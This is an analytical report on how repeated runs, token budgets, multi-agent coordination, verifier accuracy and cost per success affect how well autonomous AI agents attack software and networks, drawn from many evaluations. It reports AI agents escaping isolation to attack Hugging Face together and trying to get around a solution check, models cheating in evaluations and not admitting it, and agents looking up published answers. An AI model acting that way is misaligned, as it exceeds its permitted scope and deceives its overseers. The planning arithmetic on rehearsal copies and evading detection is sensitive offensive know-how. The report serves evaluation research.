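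Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* attributed the 6 completions in 10 mentioned earlier to a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model. The 95% confidence intervals, about 11–60% for the first result and 31–83% for the second, overlap too much for these runs alone to show that the newer checkpoint is better at this range. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, after the earlier version had failed to complete it. For GPT-5.5, AISI first reported 2 completions of The Last Ones, then 3 in the May post.

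Small improvements on each step can have a large effect on a chain this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 96.3% success rate per step would give a 30% chance of finishing, and a 98.4% rate would give a 60% chance. The real steps surely differ in difficulty, but an agent that gets stuck slightly less often will still finish far more often.

A new run also has to repeat every step from the beginning. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post on token budgets, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would therefore have produced no completions. A single run of 100 million tokens uses the same total, and it gave the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint roughly an even chance or better of completing the task.

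Once each run is long enough, more runs help again. At a per-run success rate of 30%, three runs of 100 million tokens give a 66% chance of at least one completion. The interval around that 30% is wide, so the true chance could be from 29% to 94%.

### Do harder tasks need more tokens?

AISI suggests that some attacks need long runs because tasks that take humans longer also take agents more tokens. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, it compared the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. Tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by about 1.6 to 2.

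AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. These figures rise faster than the measured exponents imply, since even an exponent of 1 means that an hour-long task takes only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The minimum for The Last Ones, 30 million tokens for a 20-hour task, is consistent with the rule's figure for an hour-long task, because the measured exponents imply between 1.5 million and 3.7 million tokens for one hour.

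However, in AISI's May results, Mythos Preview solved all six CTF tasks that take humans more than eight hours in every run, with only 2.5 million tokens per task. So human time is at best a rough guide to how long an agent's run needs to be, and the lowest token count seen so far may fall with more runs or a better model.

Some newer attacks still take very long runs. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. A technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

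Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. When runs take this long, the choice between a longer run and more parallel runs also affects how long an attack takes, because separate runs can happen at the same time but the steps of a single run can't all happen at once.

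For these two models, more runs on this range would add little. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a per-run success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence, and at that rate, two runs would produce at least one success 95% of the time. But a network error made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the agents reach protected internal services from the start. In addition, no human defenders responded, and OpenAI's safeguards were off.

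### Token limits and the pace of progress

The limit on each run also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model can complete with a given probability. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon on its CTF tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

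AISI limited those measurements to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly to keep results comparable over time and partly because the best models would otherwise solve nearly every task. But newer models gain more from additional tokens, so a low limit understates their ability more than that of older models.

When AISI repeated the estimate for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. For the best current models, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

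The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. According to AISI's May post, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it had tested. The same post says that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are too high for horizons to be calculated. AISI's later estimate uses a statistical fit that still produces a number in such cases, but that number depends partly on the fit's assumptions. The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six longest tasks at the same limit.

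Even 50 million tokens may be too few for the newest models on hard targets. A limit at that level would have cut off more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, all of which succeeded.

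## Many agents working on one target at once

When a single run takes many hours, an operator can save time by running several agents at once. The agents can be independent copies that never communicate, or they can work on the same task and share findings by reading each other's messages, for instance on a forum. In a team with assigned roles, one agent usually plans the work and others carry it out. Epoch AI notes that developers often write these roles into the software by hand.

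### Time to first success

Independent copies running in parallel have the same pass@k as successive runs. If each run succeeds with probability 0.08, eight runs have a 49% chance of at least one success in either case. If each run takes five hours, eight parallel copies finish in five hours, while successive runs could take 40. Running copies in parallel wastes some computing, because an operator who makes one run at a time can stop after the first success and would use 6.1 of the eight runs on average.

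How much time parallel copies save depends on how an agent's chance of success changes during a run. Suppose an agent that has not yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the next minute. Its time to success then follows an exponential distribution. If the mean is 10 hours, the chance that the agent is still working after t hours is e^(−t/10). The chance that eight independent agents are all still working is the eighth power of this, e^(−8t/10), so the mean time to the first success is 10/8, or 1.25 hours. Eight agents therefore reach a first success eight times as fast as one agent on average, and together they still use an average of 10 agent-hours.

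Most attacks also involve work that no agent can skip, such as reading the code. If this always takes 2 hours and the rest takes one agent 8 hours on average, a single agent averages 10 hours. Eight agents each spend the same 2 hours, but the average time for the rest falls to 8/8 = 1 hour, so they average 3 hours.

| Agents | Mean hours, no fixed part | Mean hours, 2 of them fixed | Total agent-hours, 2 hours fixed |
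|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 3 | 24 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 2.25 | 72 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 208 |

With the fixed part, adding agents can make the work at most five times as fast as with one agent, and saving the last few minutes takes many more agents. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has something like a fixed part, since no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

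Copies can also save computing if some runs get stuck. Suppose half of all runs succeed after 1 hour and the other half only after 19, so the mean is again 10. Eight agents then take 1.07 hours on average and use 8.6 agent-hours. A single agent restarted after every hour without success would take longer, two hours on average, but use only two agent-hours.

All these figures depend on the runs being independent, so they are too optimistic if the copies share a cause of failure. Agents on the same machine or network can also interfere with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. They flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

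### Duplicated work and shared mistakes

Copies of the same model often make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. When the company asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, although they could have coordinated.

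Duplicated work is less wasteful than it looks if a single attempt is unreliable. Imagine a program of 20 files, one of which contains a flaw, and 20 agents that each examine one file. If every agent that looks at the right file notices the flaw, assigning one agent to each file guarantees success, while letting each agent pick a file at random succeeds only 64% of the time. But if an agent notices the flaw only 30% of the time, the figures are 30% and 26%. Two agents on the same file are then two runs on the same problem, and the second may succeed where the first failed. A message that a file is "already checked" can do harm here, because it discourages the second look. (If the agents all prefer the same few files, the loss is larger.)

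Sharing findings helps most when an attack needs several discoveries. Suppose it needs two pieces of information, and each agent has a 20% chance of finding each one. An agent working alone finds both 4% of the time, so eight independent agents have a 28% chance that at least one of them finds both. If the agents share what they find, different agents can find the two pieces, and the chance rises to 69%.

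Sharing also spreads false reports just as easily. Eight independent agents, each with a success probability of p = 0.3, have a 94% chance of at least one success. Sharing might raise each agent's p to 0.5, which would increase that chance to 99.6%. But if there is also a 10% chance that an early mistake misleads all eight and makes them fail, the chance of at least one success drops to 90%. The group then does worse than the isolated agents, even though each agent is more likely to succeed than it would be alone.

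Agents may also fail to share important facts. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and only individual agents knew the decisive evidence for the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of cases, but groups of the other models did so in only 17–36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. These weren't security tasks, but one agent in a group attacking a network could easily hold the only fact that contradicts what the others believe.

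### Forty-five agents on a forum

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a common forum for sharing findings, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. They did not have to exploit the vulnerabilities. The agents reviewed each other's reports, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

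With Claude Mythos Preview, the group on the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. However, the two methods differed in both total compute and search area. The independent agents had to search the core directories, while the group could look anywhere and found roughly half of its flaws outside those directories. Counting all of the group's tokens but only its flaws in the core directories, it found about five per million. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure.

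Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. However, most of the additional flaws came from the group, which found well over a hundred in the core directories that the independent agents missed. The independent agents found 21 flaws, nine of which the group missed. Part of this difference must come from the group's larger budget.

The agents did divide some of the work usefully without assigned roles. They built their own tools, specialised in particular types of flaw, and kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search. It could test this by running the same 45 agents on the same projects with the same budget, but without the forum.

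The agents in the test also depended little on each other, because if one missed a flaw, that did not spoil another's search. When groups of 10 to 80 agents had to build a single game together, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a smaller share of their changes as the group grew. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 merged often while also sharing a lot of code.

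### Teams with assigned roles

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), from Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois, is an early comparison of a team of agents with a single agent. It used 14 real web flaws that became public after the GPT-4 model's training data ended. The agents received no description of the flaw, so they had to find it as well as exploit it. In the team, a planner explored the website and a manager chose among six experts. Four each specialised in one type of web flaw, one operated a vulnerability scanner, and one was a generalist.

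The team reached a pass@1 of 18% and a pass@5 of 42%, which were 4.3 and 2.0 times the results of a single GPT-4 agent. With five runs on each of the 14 flaws, these figures correspond to 13 successful runs and 6 exploited flaws for the team, compared with 3 successful runs and 3 exploited flaws for the single agent. The difference in runs is large, but the difference of three flaws could easily be chance. Replacing GPT-4 with either of two open models reduced the team's score to zero, so the team structure did not make up for a weak model.

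Each team run contains many smaller attempts. In one example, the manager called three experts three times each, and gave the last of them narrower instructions based on what the others had found. A fairer comparison would therefore be between one team run and several runs of the single agent. Five runs of the single agent exploited 21% of the flaws, slightly more than one team run did.

The team's advantage still holds if its runs cost about as much as the single agent's. Zhu and colleagues report an average cost of $4.39 per team run, compared with $3.52 for a single agent in the group's earlier work. But that earlier agent knew which flaw to exploit, so its cost is only a rough guide. The team study also did not match total compute in its main comparison.

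The researchers also tested the team with parts removed. Replacing the specialists with a generic agent halved both pass@1 and pass@5. Choosing the experts at random, without the planner and manager, cut pass@1 by a factor of 13, which must have been a single success, so good coordination mattered a great deal within this design. But removing the five or six web documents that each expert could consult also halved pass@1. If the single agent had no such documents, some of the team's advantage came from them.

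Later multi-agent systems often cost more than single agents. According to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), Anthropic found that its multi-agent system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a similar single agent. If a single-agent run has a 10% chance of success, three independent runs have a 27% chance of at least one success and four have 34%. A team using 3.75 times the tokens would therefore need to succeed nearly a third of the time to match them. This comparison is hard to make for older systems. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025), which measures its own team's costs in detail, notes that one earlier system was published without token figures.

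Dividing work by role also fails if the members can't do their parts. In *Incalmo* (2025), a language model plans an attack on a simulated network and ordinary programs carry out the individual tasks. When the researchers replaced all these programs with agents based on Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed in all three test networks. When they replaced only one program at a time, in each network the system succeeded with some replacements and failed with others. The experiment did not test whether a team does better than a single agent. Each replacement agent also had only ten interactions per task, so some might have succeeded with a larger budget.

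Results from 2026 are mixed on whether teams still help. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) finds that on web-based CTF tasks, single agents often take individually plausible steps without an overall plan, while teams with a planner work more systematically. This finding describes how the agents work but doesn't show whether the planner improves results enough to justify the extra tokens. In the tests in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), single-agent systems could outperform most multi-agent ones on CTF tasks. Teams normally use more tokens, so unequal compute is less likely to explain that result. But the systems also differed in how they planned, stored information and used tools, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork.

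*Hackers or Hallucinators?* gives a plausible reason for the change, which is that stronger models have much less trouble keeping a whole attack in context. That problem was part of the reason developers introduced teams. The multi-agent system D-CIPHER fits this explanation. It scored 22.5% on Cybench, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), while Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 89% in single runs on most of the same tasks.

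The type of task probably matters too. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) compared 180 agent configurations outside security and found that coordination greatly improved results on parallel tasks but worsened them on sequential ones. Anthropic similarly considers its multi-agent research system a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents. If this carries over to security, teams should help more with finding flaws, where agents can search different files, than with long exploits, where each step builds on the last.

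### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an outside research institute. OpenAI's own report focuses on technical lessons and gives no number of agents, but the company called METR's figure accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents divided up work and built on each other's discoveries. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and it complained of too many duplicate efforts. The agents also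 shared a mistake, putting great effort into getting around a check on their solutions that OpenAI had never implemented. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but says it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. It also warns that the AI agents it used to analyse the records may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The incident can't show how success scales with the number of agents, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks with the same budgets in isolation, or in groups of 10 or 100. A group of 100 might have got just as far. The agents that joined in were also not a random sample, because many had turned to the others after receiving an impossible task.

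## Telling true successes from false ones, and the cost of each

A hundred runs on a hard target may produce one real success among dozens of wrong answers. If the operator can't tell which result is real and picks one at random, the hundred runs are no more useful than a single run. Repetition therefore helps only if the operator can recognise a success, and the resources it requires include the time people spend checking results.

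### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose a run gives a correct result with probability p, and a wrong result that the verifier accepts with probability f. The verifier rejects everything else, and the operator then starts another run. The operator stops at the first accepted result. The chance that this happens on run j, with a correct result, is

(1 − p − f)^(j−1) · p

Adding this up over all j gives the chance that the first accepted result is correct:

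p / (p + f)

The number of runs doesn't appear in this formula. With p = 0.08 and f = 0.02, the first accepted result is correct 80% of the time, whether it arrives on the second run or the two-hundredth. More runs only make it more likely that the operator gets an accepted result at all:

| Runs allowed | Correct result | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 90% |
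| 10 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| 30 | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| 100 | 80% | 20% | about 0% |

A tester who trusted this verifier would report a pass@100 of nearly 100%.

A verifier can also reject correct results. This does little harm if the verifier never accepts wrong ones, because the operator can make more runs, but the two kinds of mistake compound when both occur. In the example, rejecting half of the correct results would lower p to 0.04 and the limit from 80% to 67%.

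With several targets, the share of correct results falls as the number of runs grows. The earlier set of ten targets, five with p = 0.5, three with p = 0.05 and two with p = 0, shows this if f is 0.02 for every target and the operator stops working on each target after its first accepted result.

| Runs per target | Correct results | False results | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.20 | 93% |
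| 10 | 5.91 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 100 | 6.95 | 2.78 | 71% |

Runs on the easy targets produce correct results early, and every accepted result on the two impossible targets is false. Going from 10 to 100 runs adds about one correct result and nearly two false ones. If a false result does as much harm as a correct one does good, the operator should stop after 16 runs per target, even if computing is free.

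Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming problems. They accepted programs that passed each problem's standard tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to find which of those were wrong. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some of these models would not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When a wrong program was counted as doing four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

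That number depends heavily on the model and the tests. For some model families, false positives rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Most of the gap between weak and strong models came from problems whose tests were poor. None of the tasks were attacks, so the value of f for a flag or a crash needs separate evidence.

### Flags, crashes, exploits and reports

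| Result | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Captured flag | The agent obtained the secret string | The agent may have looked it up or used a different flaw |
| Reproducible crash | Some input makes the program fail | The crash may have nothing to do with the intended flaw |
| Working exploit in a test copy | The attack has its intended effect on the copy | The real target may have other defences |
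| Written bug report | Very little until somebody checks it | The flaw may not exist |

In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its records of Cybench runs and found that every model it checked for guessing had guessed a flag on at least one task, and that none of the guesses was right. But GPT-5 solved Cybench tasks in three cases, and o3 in one, by finding published solutions online. Agents had also found a flag that somebody had left in a configuration file by mistake.

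A flag also doesn't show which flaw the agent used. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but used the intended flaw for 120. In most of the other cases, according to Wang and colleagues, the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby. An attacker would count all 226 of Mythos Preview's flags as successes, but 69 of them are false positives for a software maker who wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is.

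Wang and colleagues tested the AI judges that separate true successes from false ones on 58 runs that two of the researchers had labelled. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the human label on all 58. The Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed on 56, and in the other two it wrongly accepted exploits of unrelated flaws. Only the Opus judge graded Mythos Preview's runs. If it wrongly accepts 2 in 28 exploits of unrelated flaws, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes are false, which wouldn't change the ranking of the models.

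Agents also break the rules of a test to reach the flag. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat in cyber evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs. The models didn't reliably admit it when AISI asked them, so asking the agent is no substitute for a proper check.

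Crashes are easier to produce by unintended means. On one task in CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw. It instead brought the server down by flooding it with data, and the scoring program counted this as a success.

In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Bo Chen (2026) audited a published collection of 102 attempts to reproduce known flaws with language models. Many included a script that reported whether the flaw had appeared. Chen took 30 cases that had reported the flaw and repeated each test on a version of the software with the flaw repaired, and 20 still reported it. In one case, the test program caused a crash by misusing the encryption library OpenSSL in a way that would have crashed any version, and the program's own comments described it as a simulation of the flaw. In another, the attack worked, but the script reported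 a failure because it waited for a file that never appeared.

The built-in checks accepted 60% of the real reproductions and 55% of the false ones. Such a check is almost useless, because if half of the candidates are real, only 52% of the accepted ones will be. The figure of 20 out of 30 is probably too high, because for some old systems the "repaired" version came from sources that no longer supplied the repair. Nearly all the evidence also comes from a single collection, so it is weak evidence about benchmarks with careful checks, such as CyberGym.

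An agent can also write a small program that imitates the flaw instead of reproducing it in the real program. *ReproBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 known flaws in devices such as routers, gives no credit for such imitations and requires the agent to run the device's actual software.

A working exploit in a test copy is harder to fake, because the tester can look for an effect that the program could never have in normal use. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan describes such a check from January 2026. His agents attacked QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript and has no normal way to open a network connection. For one type of exploit, the harness waited for a connection from QuickJS, and any connection meant that the exploit had worked. Heelan argues that a verifier for large-scale search must be accurate, fast and able to run without a human,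 and this check meets all three conditions.

Some direct evidence suggests that such checks rarely accept a false success. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) measures whether coding agents can be led to write vulnerable software, and its verifier attacks the finished program. For a sample of 100 accepted results, people repeated each attack by hand on a fresh copy of the program, and all 100 were real. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3% of accepted results in the sampled categories are false.

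### Heelan's test of o3

When a model produces only written reports, people have to do nearly all the checking. In May 2025, Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* described a test of OpenAI's o3 on the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found a flaw there himself. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, told it what general type of flaw to look for, and made the same request 100 times. The model had no tools and couldn't run the code, so it wasn't working as an agent, and each run produced only a written answer.

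Eight runs found the known flaw, 66 reported no flaw, and 28 reports were false. These figures add up to 102 rather than 100, and Heelan doesn't explain why. Perhaps some runs contained more than one report. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did.

Only 8 of the 36 reports (22%) were correct, although the prompt strongly discouraged false reports. The 66 runs that missed the flaw take a reader almost no effort to review. The 28 false reports take much more, because each describes a plausible flaw in complicated code and an expert has to work out why it is wrong.

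Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, nearly four times as much as before, and made another 100 runs. o3 reported the known flaw in only one of them. In the other answers, he found a report of a similar, previously unknown flaw, which turned out to be real. He puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1:50, without saying how he calculated it. A scoring program that looked only for the known flaw would have counted the report of the new one as false.

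In the smaller test, a few of o3's reports also showed that Heelan's own proposed fix for the known flaw was incomplete. He noticed this only when he went back to the reports later, and he doubts he would have read every one carefully enough when so many were false.

This is an early result from one person, based mainly on one flaw and a model without tools. Agents can now test suspected flaws by running the program, which turns some reports into crashes or exploits that a machine can check. Heelan made a similar point in reply to a reader, writing that with a way to verify solutions it wouldn't matter if 99% of the output were nonsense. That is right if the verifier costs little to run and is almost never wrong. If 99% of the results are nonsense and the verifier accepts 1% of that nonsense, about half of the accepted results are false.

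### Cost per success

Cost per success, a measure AISI credits to Irregular, is the total spending on all runs divided by the number of successes. If a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the cost per success is about c/p. At AISI's average of around $10 per run, a success would cost about $33 at a 30% success rate and $200 at 5%. On Irregular's most expensive tasks, at nearly $100 per run, a 5% rate would mean nearly $2,000 per success.

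The spending limit on each run affects both the cost and the success rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. Ten succeed after spending $2 each, thirty after $4, five after $10 and five after $20. The other fifty never succeed.

| Limit per run | Successes | Total spending | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 10 | $200 | $20.00 |
| $4 | 40 | $380 | $9.50 |
| $10 | 45 | $740 | $16.44 |
| $20 | 50 | $1,290 | $25.80 |

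With a very low spending limit, nearly every run ends before the agent has got far enough, so the operator pays for many runs and gets few successes. Raising the limit to $4 lets many of them finish. Above $4, most of the runs still going will never succeed, and a higher limit mainly makes these failures more expensive. The five extra successes gained by raising the limit from $4 to $10 cost $72 each.

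AISI and Irregular both found this fall and rise on difficult tasks, AISI as the number of tokens increased and Irregular as the number of turns increased. AISI recommends finding the lowest point of the curve to avoid overspending. That suits an operator who wants the most successes for the money. But a tester who wants to know what an agent can do at all should set a higher limit, since the limit at the lowest point in the example misses ten of the fifty possible successes.

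The cost per success also depends on the scope of the task. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* compares agents that attacked one web challenge at a time with agents that had to search a whole domain containing all nine. The broad search cost 2 to 2.5 times as much per success, though still only $1 to $10. Agents doing the broad search jumped between parts of the site and rarely followed a promising lead for long.

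A common mistake is to quote the cost of the winning run. In Heelan's QuickJS experiment, the agent that solved the hardest task spent about $50, but he was running four agents in parallel and puts the true cost at nearly $150. The gap is much larger in ExploitGym, where most runs failed. Multiplying the average cost per task by the 898 tasks and dividing by the number of successes gives the last column below. (Wang and colleagues give no costs for Mythos Preview.)

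| Model | Successes | Average cost of a successful run | Average cost of all runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $8.56 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $3.75 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

GPT-5.5 had the most expensive successful runs but the lowest cost per success. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer than half as many tasks as Opus 4.6, but at a third of the cost per success, because it stopped early on most of the tasks it didn't solve. These figures also depend on the verifier. If every captured flag counts as a success, GPT-5.5's cost per success falls from $259 to $148.

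### The cost of reproducing kernel flaws

*Patch-to-PoC* gives unusually detailed costs for both successful and failed runs. Pu and colleagues had agents try to reproduce 100 kernel flaws from their patches. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 Codex at medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its highest, with one run per flaw in the first round.

| | GPT-5.1 Codex | GPT-5.1 Codex Max |
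|---|---|---|
| Flaws reproduced | 47 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| Average cost, successful runs | $2.57 | $2.49 |
| Average cost, failed runs | $6.52 | $5.96 |
| Average cost, all runs | $4.66 | $4.02 |
| Cost per success | $9.91 | $7.18 |
| Time by which 90% of successes had arrived | 39.2 minutes | 21.6 minutes |
| Time of the last success | 127.6 minutes | 33.9 minutes |
| Longest failed run | 299.7 minutes | 70.7 minutes |

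Failed runs account for 74% of the spending on GPT-5.1 Codex and 65% on Codex Max. A limit of one hour per run would have kept all of Codex Max's successes and lost only two of GPT-5.1 Codex's. It would have saved the most money on GPT-5.1 Codex, because some of its failed runs lasted for hours. But nobody knew these times beforehand, and a different set of flaws might need a longer limit.

Cost per success also varies widely by type of flaw, which the averages don't show. Codex Max reproduced 49 of the 76 ordinary flaws but only 7 of the 24 race conditions. If runs on both kinds cost $4.02 each, a success cost about $6 on the ordinary flaws and $14 on the race conditions. The real gap is probably wider, since failed runs cost more than successful ones.

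The cost per success rose quickly in later rounds. A second run of Codex Max on all 100 flaws reproduced 52, including seven that had failed the first time. A third run, on the 37 remaining flaws, reproduced one more, and later runs added none. An operator would normally repeat only the failures. In that case, if successful and failed runs each cost the same as in the first round, the seven additional successes in the second round would cost about $34 each and the one in the third about $217, compared with $7 per success in the first.

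A script counted a run as a success if the agent had delivered a proof of concept and a report and the log showed a kernel crash. Any kernel crash qualified, because it is hard to check automatically whether two crashes have the same cause. Pu and colleagues also examined Codex Max's successful runs by hand to confirm that each crash came from the right flaw. For the other runs they relied on the script, after adding rules to catch the faked crashes mentioned earlier, so the 56% is more reliable than the 47%.

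The agents had no internet access, but they might also have remembered published exploits for these flaws from training. Codex Max reproduced 59% of the flaws repaired before its training data ended and 52% of those repaired later, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing the patch's written description made a larger difference, lowering the success rate from 56% to 39% for Codex Max and from 47% to 36% for GPT-5.1 Codex.

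### Adding the cost of human checking

Pu and colleagues don't say how long their manual checks took, and the costs above include only the models. If h is the cost of checking one accepted result by hand, the full cost per true success is

[c + (p + f) · h] / p

If a person checks the results and always recognises a false one, the 80% limit from the earlier example no longer applies, because the operator can discard the false result and continue. The verifier's mistakes then create extra work, because the person has to check an average of (p + f)/p results for every true success.

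Suppose a run costs $4 and succeeds 8% of the time, and an expert who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour per result, so h is $50. The values of f in the table correspond to a perfect verifier, the verifier in the earlier example, and reports as unreliable as o3's.

| f | Results to check per true success | Computing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| 0.02 | 1.25 | $50 | $62.50 | $112.50 |
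| 0.28 | 4.5 | $50 | $225 | $275 |

When reports are unreliable, halving the price of computing would save $25 per true success, while an automatic test that removed 95% of the false reports and kept all the correct ones would save about $166. With 50 false reports for every real flaw, checking alone would cost $2,550 per real flaw.

Under the same assumptions, checking would account for most of the cost of Codex Max's first round in the kernel study. The computing cost about $402, and checking the 56 successes at $50 each would add $2,800. The total is about $57 per success, eight times the computing cost alone. Failed runs add no human time because the script rejects them. For the last success, in the third round, computing is the larger cost, at about $217 compared with $50 for checking.

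Running more agents in parallel shortens the time the runs take, but not the time needed to check their results. Even if all 100 of Heelan's first runs had finished at the same moment, reading the 36 reports at half an hour each would have taken one expert 18 hours.

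## Targets that change or respond between attempts

Most of the results so far come from targets that testers can restore before every run. An agent can attack a program on the operator's own computer ten thousand times and face an identical copy each time. A service on the internet may lock an account after several wrong passwords or limit the number of requests per minute. It may also record failures and alert staff, who can block the attacker or patch the flaw. A failed run on such a target can make the next one less likely to succeed, or prevent it.

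### Resettable and stateful targets

Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if earlier actions change it irreversibly and affect how it behaves later. Their examples include login pages that lock accounts and websites that block an address after an attempted database injection. A target is resettable ("non-stateful" in their terms) if the attacker can return it to its initial state or has many identical copies.

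The same type of attack can face either a resettable or a stateful target. Wei and colleagues give malware that guesses passwords on network services as an example of the resettable kind, but their main example of the stateful kind is a login page. The difference is whether the service counts wrong guesses, which the defender decides.

The difference between a retry and a new run matters less on a live service. The agent's operator can clear its memory but not the service's logs, so the defender sees one continuing series of failures. Each failed action within a run also adds to the risk of detection, which benchmark success rates don't reflect. If a run contains 40 failed actions and the defender has an independent 1% chance of noticing each, there is a 33% chance that the defender notices at least one.

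Wei and colleagues allowed only one run against stateful targets, which is a simplification because many services tolerate several failures. They used the same CTF tasks for both kinds of target, so no target responded to the agent.

### Rehearsing on a copy

Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can gather information about a live target, reproduce its behaviour and practise on the copy. If a company uses widely available software, for example, the attacker can install the same version and develop an exploit there. The attacker can reset the copy between attempts, so the large gains from repeated runs apply to this stage. The copy lacks the company's passwords, network layout and monitoring, so the stages that depend on them remain stateful.

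Suppose 8% of runs produce a working exploit, and such an exploit succeeds on the live system 80% of the time. An attacker who has to develop and use the exploit in a single run on the live system succeeds 6.4% of the time. An attacker who first makes a hundred runs on a copy will almost certainly have a working exploit, so a single live attempt succeeds about 80% of the time. The benefit of practising on a copy depends on how closely it matches the target. An exploit developed on a copy without the target's defences may never work on the live system.

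### The ceiling that detection imposes

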